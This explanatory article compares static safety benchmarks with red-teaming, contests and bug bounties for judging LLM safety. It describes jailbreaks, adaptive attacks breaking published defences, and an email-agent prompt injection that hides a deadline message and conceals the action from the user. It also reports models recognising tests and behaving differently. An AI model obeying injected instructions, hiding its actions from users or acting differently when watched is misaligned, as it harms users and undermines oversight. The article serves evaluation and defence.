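# Evaluating AI model safety with static benchmarks and with adversarial feedback from deployment

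## Two kinds of evidence about a model's safety

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, have to judge whether each new model is safe enough to release and, after release, whether it is safe enough to keep available. A model may stay in use for months while strangers look for ways to misuse it, and at any point the company, an auditor or a government may conclude that it should be withdrawn. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports, for example, that the company suspended its Claude Fable 5 model in June 2026, three days after launching it.

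People who evaluate a model's safety rely on two kinds of evidence. A static benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed scoring rule, which testers run the same way on every model. Deployment-time adversarial feedback is evidence from people trying to make a released or nearly released model misbehave. It comes from contests, bounties, outside reports or live use.

### Three questions

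Whether to release a model depends on how often it misbehaves in ordinary use, how much effort it takes to break, and how bad the result is when it breaks. A model can do well on any one of these and badly on another.

The prevalence of a misbehaviour is how often it occurs in ordinary use. Safety tests are a poor guide to prevalence because of how testers choose the prompts. Google's developer guide *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI* explains that an ordinary test set should match the mix of requests the product will receive, whereas testers fill an adversarial set with prompts that are likely to provoke a failure. A model that fails on 5% of an adversarial set could fail in one in a hundred real conversations or one in ten million.

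Effort is easier to measure, at least for someone with access to skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Experts at the institute, a government body, tried to jailbreak both systems, which means getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. On each, they found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of blocked behaviour, for requests about biological misuse. One jailbreak took 10 minutes and used a publicly known weakness, while the other took more than 7 hours and required a new technique. A tester who recorded only whether an expert could break the model would have given both systems the same score.

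Severity is how much harm a successful attack makes possible, not how often attacks succeed. The institute measures a model's compliance with requests it should refuse, but warns that this may not indicate risk, because the answers can be wrong or too hard for a novice to use. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks partly on "capability gain", which is how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, including weaker AI models. A jailbreak that works every time may matter very little on that criterion.

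A single safety score is therefore hard to interpret. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue against such scores on related grounds in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies. They want evaluators to report a model's capability, its robustness and its developer's disclosures separately.

### From fixed tests to live use

Much of the evidence lies between a list of prompts and a product with millions of users. A large part of it comes from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. The table lists the sources from most fixed to most live.

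| Source | Who attacks | What they attack | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt set | Nobody during the test; the authors wrote the prompts beforehand | Often the model without the rest of the product | Whoever runs the test, and often the public |
| In-house red-teaming | Staff, hired workers or invited experts | A model before or around its release | The developer, which may publish a summary |
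| Public contest | Anyone who signs up | Several models in staged tasks | Organisers and sponsors, then readers of the results |
| Bug bounty | Outside researchers, usually for a reward | The product with its safeguards on | The developer or organiser that runs the bounty |
| Outside report | Anyone who comes upon a weakness | The released product | Usually the developer, sometimes a government or the public |
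| Live traffic | Real users, most of them not attackers | The released product | The developer, unless it shares the data |

AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests from 2023, is a typical fixed set. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that AdvBench was the most reused dataset among them. Its requests have stayed the same since 2023, regardless of the defences developers have added.

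Contests bring in people who can adapt their attacks as they go. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models from nine developers. The organisers gave feedback in real time and hid the models' names so that participants would not choose targets by reputation. Gray Swan, the company that hosts the contest, has since made it a regular event. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection, it ran six times between late 2025 and August 2026, and Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week public bounty on production agents, which are finished products in which a model uses tools and takes actions for a customer.

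Live traffic is the only listed source that includes ordinary users in their real proportions. Developers can search it for attacks after the fact. They can also use it for deployment simulation, which replays past conversations with a new model to forecast how it will behave once released.

The types of evidence further down the table are more realistic but less controlled. A fixed set gives every model the same prompts, so a comparison between two scores may be fair. But a released model will face adaptive attackers, who change their approach in response to its defences, and a fixed set can't reproduce this. Contests and bounties can attract such attackers, but the organisers can't make them try equally hard on every model. In live traffic, even the number of attacks is uncertain, because the developer counts only the ones it notices.

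Staged tests of every kind also face the problem of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no model reasoning openly about deliberately underperforming, but in a few cases a model noticed the evaluation and acted differently. So few cases would hardly change an average score, but they make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour outside one.

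### Attacks, judges and success rates

A jailbreak is an attack by the user. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to make the model act against the user's wishes. The danger grows with what the model can do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes scenarios from the Gray Swan contest that include leaks of private data, destruction of data, and payments the user never intended.

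Either sort of attack may transfer, meaning that an attack found on one model also works on another. Old attacks are useful for testing new models only to the extent that they transfer.

The usual way to summarise a set of attacks is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = successful attacks ÷ attempts

A judge decides which attacks succeeded. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for refusal phrases, or another model.

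The same model answers can produce different attack success rates, depending on how the tester counts successes and how strict the judge is. Suppose a tester tries each of 20 harmful requests 10 times, making 200 attempts. The judge marks 12 answers as harmful, spread over 8 of the requests. The attack success rate is 12 ÷ 200, or 6%. If the tester instead counts a request as broken when any of its 10 tries succeeds, the rate is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. A stricter judge might reject 4 of the 12 answers as too vague to help anyone, which would lower the 6% to 4%.

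Published figures differ for the same reasons. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how repeated tries raise the success rate. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 98% when p = 1% and k = 392. The figure of 392 comes from a real study that sampled 392 answers per request for its own technique but only one for the rival technique, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. Because the number of tries differed, those rates can't show which technique is better.

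A success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt and who judges it. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) describes a public contest in which 83.2% of submitted prompts succeeded, compared with 7.7% of prompts tried in the practice area, because people mostly submit what already works. Wan and colleagues ran eight automated judges on the same outputs from two models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Some of those judges counted any answer that was not a refusal, while others required something closer to real harm. A success rate reported without its counting rule and judge is therefore close to useless for comparing models.

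### Layers of protection

An attacker targeting a finished product usually has to get past more than the model. Developers first train the model to refuse dangerous requests. They then add safeguard classifiers, which are smaller models that check requests or outputs and block those they classify as harmful. They also review past account activity for patterns of abuse and may ban the people responsible. Anthropic calls this combination "defense in depth" and says that no single layer is perfect.

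Classifiers can block harmless requests or let harmful ones through, and a developer can choose which mistake to have more of. Anthropic set the classifiers on Fable 5 to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, even though this annoys legitimate users. An attack can therefore get past the classifier without reaching anything dangerous, because the request it unblocked was blocked only as part of that margin. Whether a judge records that attack as a success depends on whether they count every bypass or only those that lead to harm.

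The layers also determine what a test can measure. A benchmark run on the model alone measures trained refusal but not the classifiers. A one-off list of prompts cannot measure account bans, since these depend on a person's behaviour over time. The outer layers offer little protection for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users can switch off the additional monitoring and cheaply remove the trained refusals, and that the developer cannot patch a copy it doesn't host. Even on closed systems, the institute found protection uneven, with biological misuse much better defended against than most other categories. Its experts have nonetheless found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested.

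### Where the methods came from

Researchers were pitting people against language models before chatbots were common. In the late 2010s, models were overtaking fixed benchmarks within a year or so of publication, some by exploiting accidental patterns in the data. For *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) instead collected new examples in rounds. The task was natural language inference: given a passage, decide whether a sentence is true, false or neither. A crowdworker received a passage and one of those labels and tried to write a sentence that fitted the label but fooled the model. Two other people checked each success, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then trained a stronger model on the collected examples and repeated the process. Verified errors fell from 18% of examples in the first round to 8% in the second, and were 9% in the third, which used more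 varied texts. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned the procedure into a public platform with four tasks, *Dynabench*. They argued that the worst case matters more than the average for systems in critical use, but granted that text written to fool a model may be unnatural. In one earlier experiment, training on adversarial questions alone had made models worse at ordinary ones. They advised testing on every round, past and current, and on any good static test set.

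Red-teaming of language models for harmful output took shape in 2022. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, began with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after hostile users got it to post racist tweets. To find such failures earlier, they had one model write questions, a chatbot answer them and a classifier judge the answers. Half a million questions drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. When they trained the question-writing model to provoke offence, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of its questions shared a single word, so the higher rate came from a much narrower range of questions. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. About 50 of the workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Some of the models were safeguarded by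 a prompt of 14 example conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. This kind of prompting had been effective in Anthropic's earlier static evaluations, but under attack the prompted models were not significantly harder to break than models with no safeguard.

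## Running a fixed safety benchmark and checking whether its score holds

Despite results like Anthropic's, evaluators still rely heavily on fixed benchmarks, which cost little to run and test every model the same way. How informative a score is depends on which harms the testers cover, how they word the prompts, how they configure the model, and what they count as a failure.

### From a list of harms to a score

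*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025) presented a safety benchmark intended as an industry standard. MLCommons, the consortium that runs it, tests chatbots on twelve categories of hazard with about 24,000 prompts per language, and keeps half of the prompts private for official tests. It grades each model against a reference system. For example, a "Good" model gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating answers as the reference. The main test contains no jailbreaks. A separate version with jailbreaks was still a draft in June 2026, and MLCommons withheld the names of the models it had tested.

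A newer benchmark from the research organisation FAR.AI focuses on jailbreaks and names the models tested. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe step by step how they tested models from four leading developers in June and July 2026.

Timm and colleagues first chose five kinds of harm: helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons, and with cyberattacks. Developers have put most of their safeguarding effort into biological weapons and cyberattacks, so Timm and colleagues reason that a model that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere too. But a model that resists attacks in all five domains might still help with fraud or harassment.

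Next they assembled 360 requests, 72 for each domain. Half are technical questions whose answers would be harmful whatever the asker's intentions. A language model drafted these, three other models rated the drafts, and two outside experts reviewed each one the team selected. The experts looked for requests that nobody could reword into an innocent question, because when a request is ambiguous, a judge can't tell whether answering it is a failure. The other half are less technical and have an obviously harmful purpose.

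A benchmark made only of harmful requests would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by pairing each of its 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risk and 22 for refusing harmless requests, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and almost zero for needless refusals.

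Plain requests no longer separate the leading models well. When Timm and colleagues sent their chemistry and explosives requests directly, every model refused almost all of them. To find differences, the team wrapped the requests in jailbreaks built from 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked another 500. Every attack, including any follow-up message, is fixed in advance, so its wording doesn't depend on the model's replies.

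The settings have to be the same for every model, or at least not differ in ways that favour one. Timm and colleagues accessed all the models through their developers' APIs and ran them at high reasoning levels, since a model that reasons for longer is generally harder to jailbreak. For the two models that looked strongest in pilot tests, they did the initial screening at a medium level. That should have made those models easier to jailbreak, so the difference didn't favour them.

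Sending all 1,500 attacks with all 360 requests to four models would have taken more than two million conversations, so the team first tried each attack on a few requests and ran only the promising attacks on the full set. This saves a lot of money, but it excludes any attack that happens to fail on the small sample, even one that would have worked on most of the other requests.

An automated judge then scored each answer on whether it complied, whether it was relevant to the request, and how much of the harmful content on a prepared checklist it contained. An attack counted as a success only if the answer passed a threshold on all three. In a check against human labels, the judge missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the other answers as successes, so the published counts are more likely too low than too high.

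Finally, the team counted universal jailbreaks, which they defined as attacks that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one domain. The table gives the counts for each developer's latest model, with 95% confidence intervals from the Wilson formula, which Timm and colleagues use.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 95% interval for the rate | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
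|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 5.0% to 8.0% | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 1.1% to 2.8% | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0% to 0.4% | 0 |

The intervals for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't overlap, so the difference between them is unlikely to be chance. But 6% of the random attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. Both figures are correct, but each describes the model under a particular collection of attacks and would change with a different collection.

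### How much a clean score shows

Testing found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A finite test can find no failures even when the true failure rate is above zero, and a short calculation shows how high that rate could be.

Suppose a model fails on an unknown share p of requests of a certain type. If a tester draws n such requests independently, the chance that the model handles all of them safely is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time, and so solves:

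(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. With 300 prompts and no failures, the 95% upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 prompts about one time in twenty. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) uses an exact interval for benchmark scores that reduces to the same formula when there are no failures and the whole 5% goes on the upper side.

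A tighter bound of 0.1% needs 3,000 prompts, and a bound of 0.01% needs 30,000. AILuminate's top grade, "Excellent", requires fewer than 0.1% violating answers. Its 12,000 private prompts are enough to support that claim for a system overall, but may not be enough for a single hazard. If the prompts were spread evenly, each of the twelve hazards would have 1,000, and even a result with no violating answers would leave a bound of 0.3%.

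The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent. Beyer and colleagues point out that popular prompt sets such as AdvBench are highly repetitive. If 300 prompts are really 30 ideas, each worded ten ways, the effective sample size may be closer to 30 than 300, and the bound closer to 10% than 1%.

A more serious limitation is that the bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. A clean score on 300 plain English requests is no evidence of how the model will handle requests in another language, requests that emerge over a long conversation, or requests inside a jailbreak nobody has invented yet. Adding 3,000 more prompts of the same kind tightens the bound but provides no evidence about these other cases.

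Even where the bound does apply, 1% can be a lot, because an attacker can try many times.

### What fixed benchmarks do well

Fixed benchmarks are particularly good at detecting regressions, where a new version is worse than the old one, because every model faces the same attacks. Timm and colleagues ran the same attacks on Grok 4.3 and its successor, Grok 4.5. The expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological requests on the older model and none on the newer one. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one or more, and the random attacks included more in total on the newer model. Someone who tested only biology would have concluded that the update had fixed the problem.

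Developers also use this approach internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes regression testing in which the company checks that a new model resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. An old attack is useful here even if attackers no longer have reason to try it, because a new model that fails against it has lost resistance that an earlier model had.

Fixed tests are also cheap. Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by trying random combinations costs about $58 for Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which a university group or a small regulator could afford. The random attacks were weaker than the expert's, but they exposed the same weaknesses. Across the ten pairings of those two models with the five domains, the two sets of success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. This agreement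 may not extend to attacks of a different design, because the sample is small and the expert used the same 67 components.

Other people can also reproduce the results if the testers publish their materials. Knight and colleagues released their 500 adversarial prompts, along with the harmless counterparts and the yes-or-no questions for scoring each answer. Anyone who doubts a score can rerun the test or dispute a particular question. Nobody can rerun a contest this way, because the participants will have learned from it.

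### How scores mislead

A benchmark stops being informative when the top models all score about the same, which is called saturation. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, most of them tests of ability rather than safety, in which 29 were highly saturated. Safety tests saturate too. OpenAI dropped two of its prompt-injection tests for this reason, and GPT-6 Astra now scores 99.99% on a test of whether users can override higher-priority instructions.

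When scores are close to 100%, failure rates are easier to interpret than success rates. On another of OpenAI's prompt-injection tests, the defence's success rate rose by less than four points with GPT-6 Astra, from 96.23% to 99.79%, but its failure rate fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI has also replaced some saturated safety tests with harder conversations based on real use. It chose cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

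Public prompts can leak into training data, accidentally or deliberately. A model may then have memorised the answers to a mathematics test, or learned to refuse the particular requests in a safety test. The safety score is still accurate for those requests, but it is poor evidence of how the model handles others. Beyer and colleagues give the example of R2D2, a defence that involved training a model against one automated attack. The model held up fairly well against other attacks with the same kind of target but remained vulnerable to one that worked differently. A model may also recognise a familiar test and behave better because of it.

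Keeping prompts private reduces leakage but makes the results harder for outsiders to check. MLCommons compromises by publishing 12,000 practice prompts and keeping another 12,000 private for official tests.

Attacks become less effective over time. Timm and colleagues adapted published jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected developers to have patched the exact versions. A high refusal rate on old attacks may therefore show only that the developer has already seen them.

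New attack prompts introduce a different bias, because testers often keep the ones that broke an existing model. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the system card, OpenAI also describes a fixed jailbreak set that it made by instructing attacker models to break its earlier models, and warns that those earlier models do worse on the set as a result. If the cyber tests have a similar origin, part of the gap between Astra and Sol comes from the choice of prompts. Half the prompts in the fixed set came from an attacker model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, which makes Astra's own score more convincing but leaves the older models at the same disadvantage. Knight and colleagues tried to limit the bias by having their red-teamers attack models from many developers. About a fifth of the prompts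 came from attacks on models from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the last fifth from attacks on other developers' models.

Small samples also make benchmark scores imprecise. Beyer and colleagues found that common jailbreak sets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and that some studies use as few as 40 of them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the success rate is 50%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. Even a ten-point gap between two models on such a test would not be statistically significant by the usual standard, if the two runs are independent. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

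Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that small sets make research faster and cheaper and are adequate when an effect is large. If an attack succeeds on 45 of 50 prompts, the confidence interval for its success rate starts at about 78%, which is enough to show that the system is unsafe. If the attack succeeds on none of the 50, by the rule of three its true success rate could still be as high as 6%, so 50 prompts are far too few to show that a system is safe.

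Inconsistent settings make scores hard to compare even when the prompts are identical. Beyer and colleagues ran one well-known automated attack against one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and varied only details that a careful researcher could reasonably set either way, such as the template that formats the conversation and the numerical precision of the model's weights. The attack's success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It was 47% without the system message, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. Two papers could therefore report very different success rates for the same attack and model without either having made a mistake.

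Testers often set the model to always choose its most probable next word, so that each run gives the same answer. Chatbots in normal use choose with some randomness, so a model that looks safe in testing can still give users harmful answers a meaningful share of the time. A benchmark that takes one fixed answer per prompt will miss these answers.

### When the attacker adapts

More prompts, private test sets and better reporting can fix most of these faults. A harder problem is that a fixed attack can't adapt to the defence being tested.

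Even fixed attacks lower models' safety scores. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" on AILuminate under ordinary use. When MLCommons ran its draft jailbreak test on 39 models, every model scored lower than it had without the attacks. MLCommons cautions that its automated judge isn't yet accurate enough for high-stakes decisions, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

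*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the main test of what happens when the attacker can adapt. Its researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, took twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had mostly used fixed attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues attacked the same defences with methods that revise each attempt based on the result of the last one, and gave those methods plenty of computing power. They also checked successful attacks by hand to exclude any that had only fooled the automated scoring.

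| Kind of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching: over 95%; RPO: 98% |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers: 100%; StruQ: every case tested; MetaSecAlign: 96% |
| A separate classifier that screens for attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor: over 90%; PIGuard: 71% |
| A hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | Data Sentinel: every case tested; MELON: 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

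MetaSecAlign shows the contrast most clearly because both of its figures come from the same agent benchmark. The attack success rate was 2% with the benchmark's fixed attacks and 96% with adaptive ones. For Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, the rate rose from as little as 1% to over 95%. These figures are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test set-up where they could.

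They also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences. The contestants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. On a smaller selection of scenarios, the contestants again had a 100% success rate, and an automated search had 69%. A scenario counts as broken if any contestant broke it, so the comparison is between a crowd and a single program and doesn't mean that a typical contestant was better than the program.

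A defence can therefore stop nearly all fixed attacks and still offer almost no resistance to someone who studies it. The result is less informative about finished products, because Nasr and colleagues mostly tested each defence on its own, whereas a commercial system usually has several layers. They also got past combinations of classifiers, but in the automated attacks on classifiers, the attacker could see the classifier's confidence score, which a real attacker usually can't.

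*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tested two commercial models with 7,826 harmful requests and four families of automated attack. A panel of three models confirmed each success. Both models resisted most of the attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt. Adaptive attacks still had an advantage, but their success rates no longer exceeded 90%. Since all the attacks were automated, the results don't show how well a skilled person with time to spare would have done.

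Some developers now run both fixed and adaptive tests. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks and against automated attackers that converse with the model and change strategy as they go. The company reports results by the number of attempts an attacker gets, and the model passes only if it stays safe in every attempt. A model that fails 1% of attempts, independently of one another, would pass 90% of the time against 10 attempts and 37% of the time against 100. Astra did better than earlier models on the adaptive test, which used attackers quite different from those in its training.

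### Measuring the effort to break a system

Few real attackers have the resources that Nasr and colleagues gave theirs. A petty fraudster may give up after ten minutes, and a defence that stops petty fraudsters is worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept part of this objection. They tested whether attackers could break each defence, not how hard it was, and they agree that classifiers are useful against unsophisticated attacks. But they would not count a defence as truly secure if an attacker could defeat it with a day's work on a cluster of ordinary AI chips. The contest also weakens the objection, because people broke every scenario with limited information about the system and limited feedback from it.

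The UK AI Security Institute values partial protection more highly. Its experts have broken every system they have tested, yet it argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay when dangerous uses become easy and widespread, giving governments and others time to prepare. On this view, evaluations should measure how much effort an attack takes.

The institute measures effort in hours of expert time, and its 7-hour jailbreak took roughly forty times as long as its 10-minute one. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported a similar gap between types of request, with about 5 hours of work needed for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. A single time for a whole model would hide differences of that size. Davies also estimated that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

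More capable models have not been reliably more resistant to attack. The institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attack in a public contest, and the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute attributes most of the difference between systems to how much work the developer puts into safeguards, so an evaluator can't assume that next year's model will be safer because it is more capable.

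Timm and colleagues measure an attacker's effort in dollars. If 63 of 1,000 random attacks are universal jailbreaks, an attacker should expect to try about 16 before finding one. Timm and colleagues multiply the number of tries by the cost of each and correct for near-duplicate attacks, which gives the figure of $58 for Grok 4.5. If no attack on a model succeeds, this method gives only a minimum cost. By the rule of three, no successes in 1,000 tries means a success rate of at most 0.3%, so the attacker should expect to need more than 300 tries and might never succeed. Timm and colleagues therefore publish lower bounds for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They estimate that the cost of breaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold.

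A developer can also report how hard it searched for failures, because a report that a search found nothing means little without that information. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one A100 chip, or about 80 years, to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. This figure measures search effort, not the model's strength.

Measures of effort also have weaknesses. The time an attack takes depends on which expert attempts it, and a figure from one team working on one system has no confidence interval. The institute (AISI) expects a novice to take far longer than its own staff, but if the jailbreak is posted on a forum, only the first attacker has to spend the seven hours. Automation can also make an old estimate obsolete. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm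 and colleagues left that technique and every other attack that adapts to its target out of their benchmark, because running such searches across their whole test would have cost too much.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has undergone both kinds of test. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute's researchers took six hours in spring 2026 to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final version. At the end of June, Timm and colleagues ran their 1,500 fixed attacks on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, including cyber. The updates may have worked, or the fixed attacks may have been too weak to reveal what the experts had found. More fixed prompts of the same sort could not show which explanation is right,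 but another expert attempt on the updated system could.

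## Collecting attacks through contests and bug bounties

Expert attacks are expensive, and a developer's own staff can think of only a limited number of ideas, so developers also pay outsiders to attack their models. In a contest, people compete for prizes over a few days or weeks. In a bug bounty, the organiser pays for each finding that meets its rules, and the offer may stay open for months. Both attract the adaptive attackers that a fixed benchmark lacks, but the organiser's rules strongly affect what those attackers look for and how much they find.

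### What the organiser decides

An organiser has to choose which part of a system people will attack. The organisers of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the Gray Swan contest with 464 participants, wanted to compare models, so they asked developers to switch off any extra classifiers and filters. Anthropic's bounties have mostly tested classifiers instead. Neither result can replace the other, because a model that is easy to trick in the contest may be protected by good filters in a finished product, and classifiers trained to block answers about weapons won't stop an agent from deleting someone's email.

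The organiser also chooses who may take part. Anyone could enter the Arena. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic picked 405 people from 800 applicants for its first classifier bounty, based on experience, available time and ethical judgment. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) explains that a later bounty was kept invite-only so that staff could answer submissions quickly. Selecting participants may exclude good attackers, who don't always have the expected background. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer on the company's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

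Prize rules can reward the number of successes, the first success, or only the most serious kind. A judge has to decide quickly what counts as a success, because participants use each verdict to plan their next attempt. The judge is therefore part of the test conditions, whereas a real attacker who obtains instructions for something dangerous has no judge to confirm that the instructions are correct.

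The Arena's organisers gave each model a random name that differed for each participant, to keep participants from choosing targets by reputation. They listed the models alphabetically by these names, so the default choice was random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

Finally, the organiser decides what participants may publish. A published attack helps other researchers, but also anyone who wants to misuse the model. Anthropic asked people in a public trial to follow its responsible disclosure policy. Kahn reports that Gray Swan also runs private arenas, sometimes with models that have no guardrails, for vetted participants who sign nondisclosure agreements. Such restrictions are reasonable for dangerous material, but they mean outsiders must trust the organiser's count of successful attacks.

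### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Arena had a $40,000 prize pool and ran for three weeks. Participants worked on 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved agents using tools such as email or shopping software, 15 coding agents, and 8 agents operating a screen with a mouse and keyboard. In each scenario, a user had already given the agent a harmless task. The participant could insert text in one place that an outsider might control, such as an incoming email or a comment in a code file. The agent then took one turn, in which it could use its tools several times.

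*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* gives the example of an agent that sorts a user's email. The attacker wants it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so the user misses the deadline. The attack succeeds only if the agent does this and its final reply doesn't reveal the attacker's instruction or the harmful action. Users often read only that reply, since the full log of an agent's actions can be long and hard to follow.

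Two judges therefore assessed most attacks. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, for example by calling a particular tool with particular details. A language model then scored the final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, including concealment, and every score had to pass a threshold of 7. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, 7 used only the program and 2 used only the language model. The organisers based the threshold on experience from earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data.

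After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 271,588 attempts. Participants saw the agent's response to each attempt before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted 67,634. The judges accepted 8,648 submissions as successes, or 3.2% of attempts and 12.8% of submissions. The organisers calculated their published success rates per attempt, excluding four pilot scenarios. These rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

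The concealment rule lowered the rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second judge in about 53% of those, which gives its 8.5% rate. Claude Opus 4.5's reply passed in 24%, so it must have taken the harmful action in about 2% of attempts. The higher figures are more relevant to someone who worries about unwanted payments whether or not the agent admits to them.

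Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A model can therefore have an attack success rate as low as 0.5% and still have a weakness that somebody could find in about a third of the tasks.

Successful attacks increased roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. Attackers showed no sign of running out of ideas, and the more robust models kept failing at low but steady rates. For a few models, successes rose more steeply between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an effective strategy and reused it. Because the number of successes depends so much on the number of attempts, a raw count is of little use for comparing models.

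### What the Arena's rates mean

The organisers call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess what the user had asked for, which tools the agent had and, in the email example, how to identify the right message. The missing filters also made attacks easier. More realistic scenarios may lower the rates further. Attacks on coding agents, whose scenarios came from real transcripts, succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 4.8% for other tool use and 3.1% for computer use. The organisers suggest that the coding transcripts may have been more similar to the models' safety training material.

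The rates don't measure how often agents do harm in practice either, because every attempt counted was an attack. Estimating that would also require knowing how often attackers target agents, and a contest provides no evidence about that.

However, the upper bound doesn't cover attackers who build up an attack over several turns. The published rates are also averages over all participants, including beginners, so a skilled attacker may succeed more often even under the same conditions.

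A low success rate can also add up over many attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 39% in 100 attempts and 92% in 500. An agent that reads thousands of outside documents could face that many attempts if enough of the documents contained attacks.

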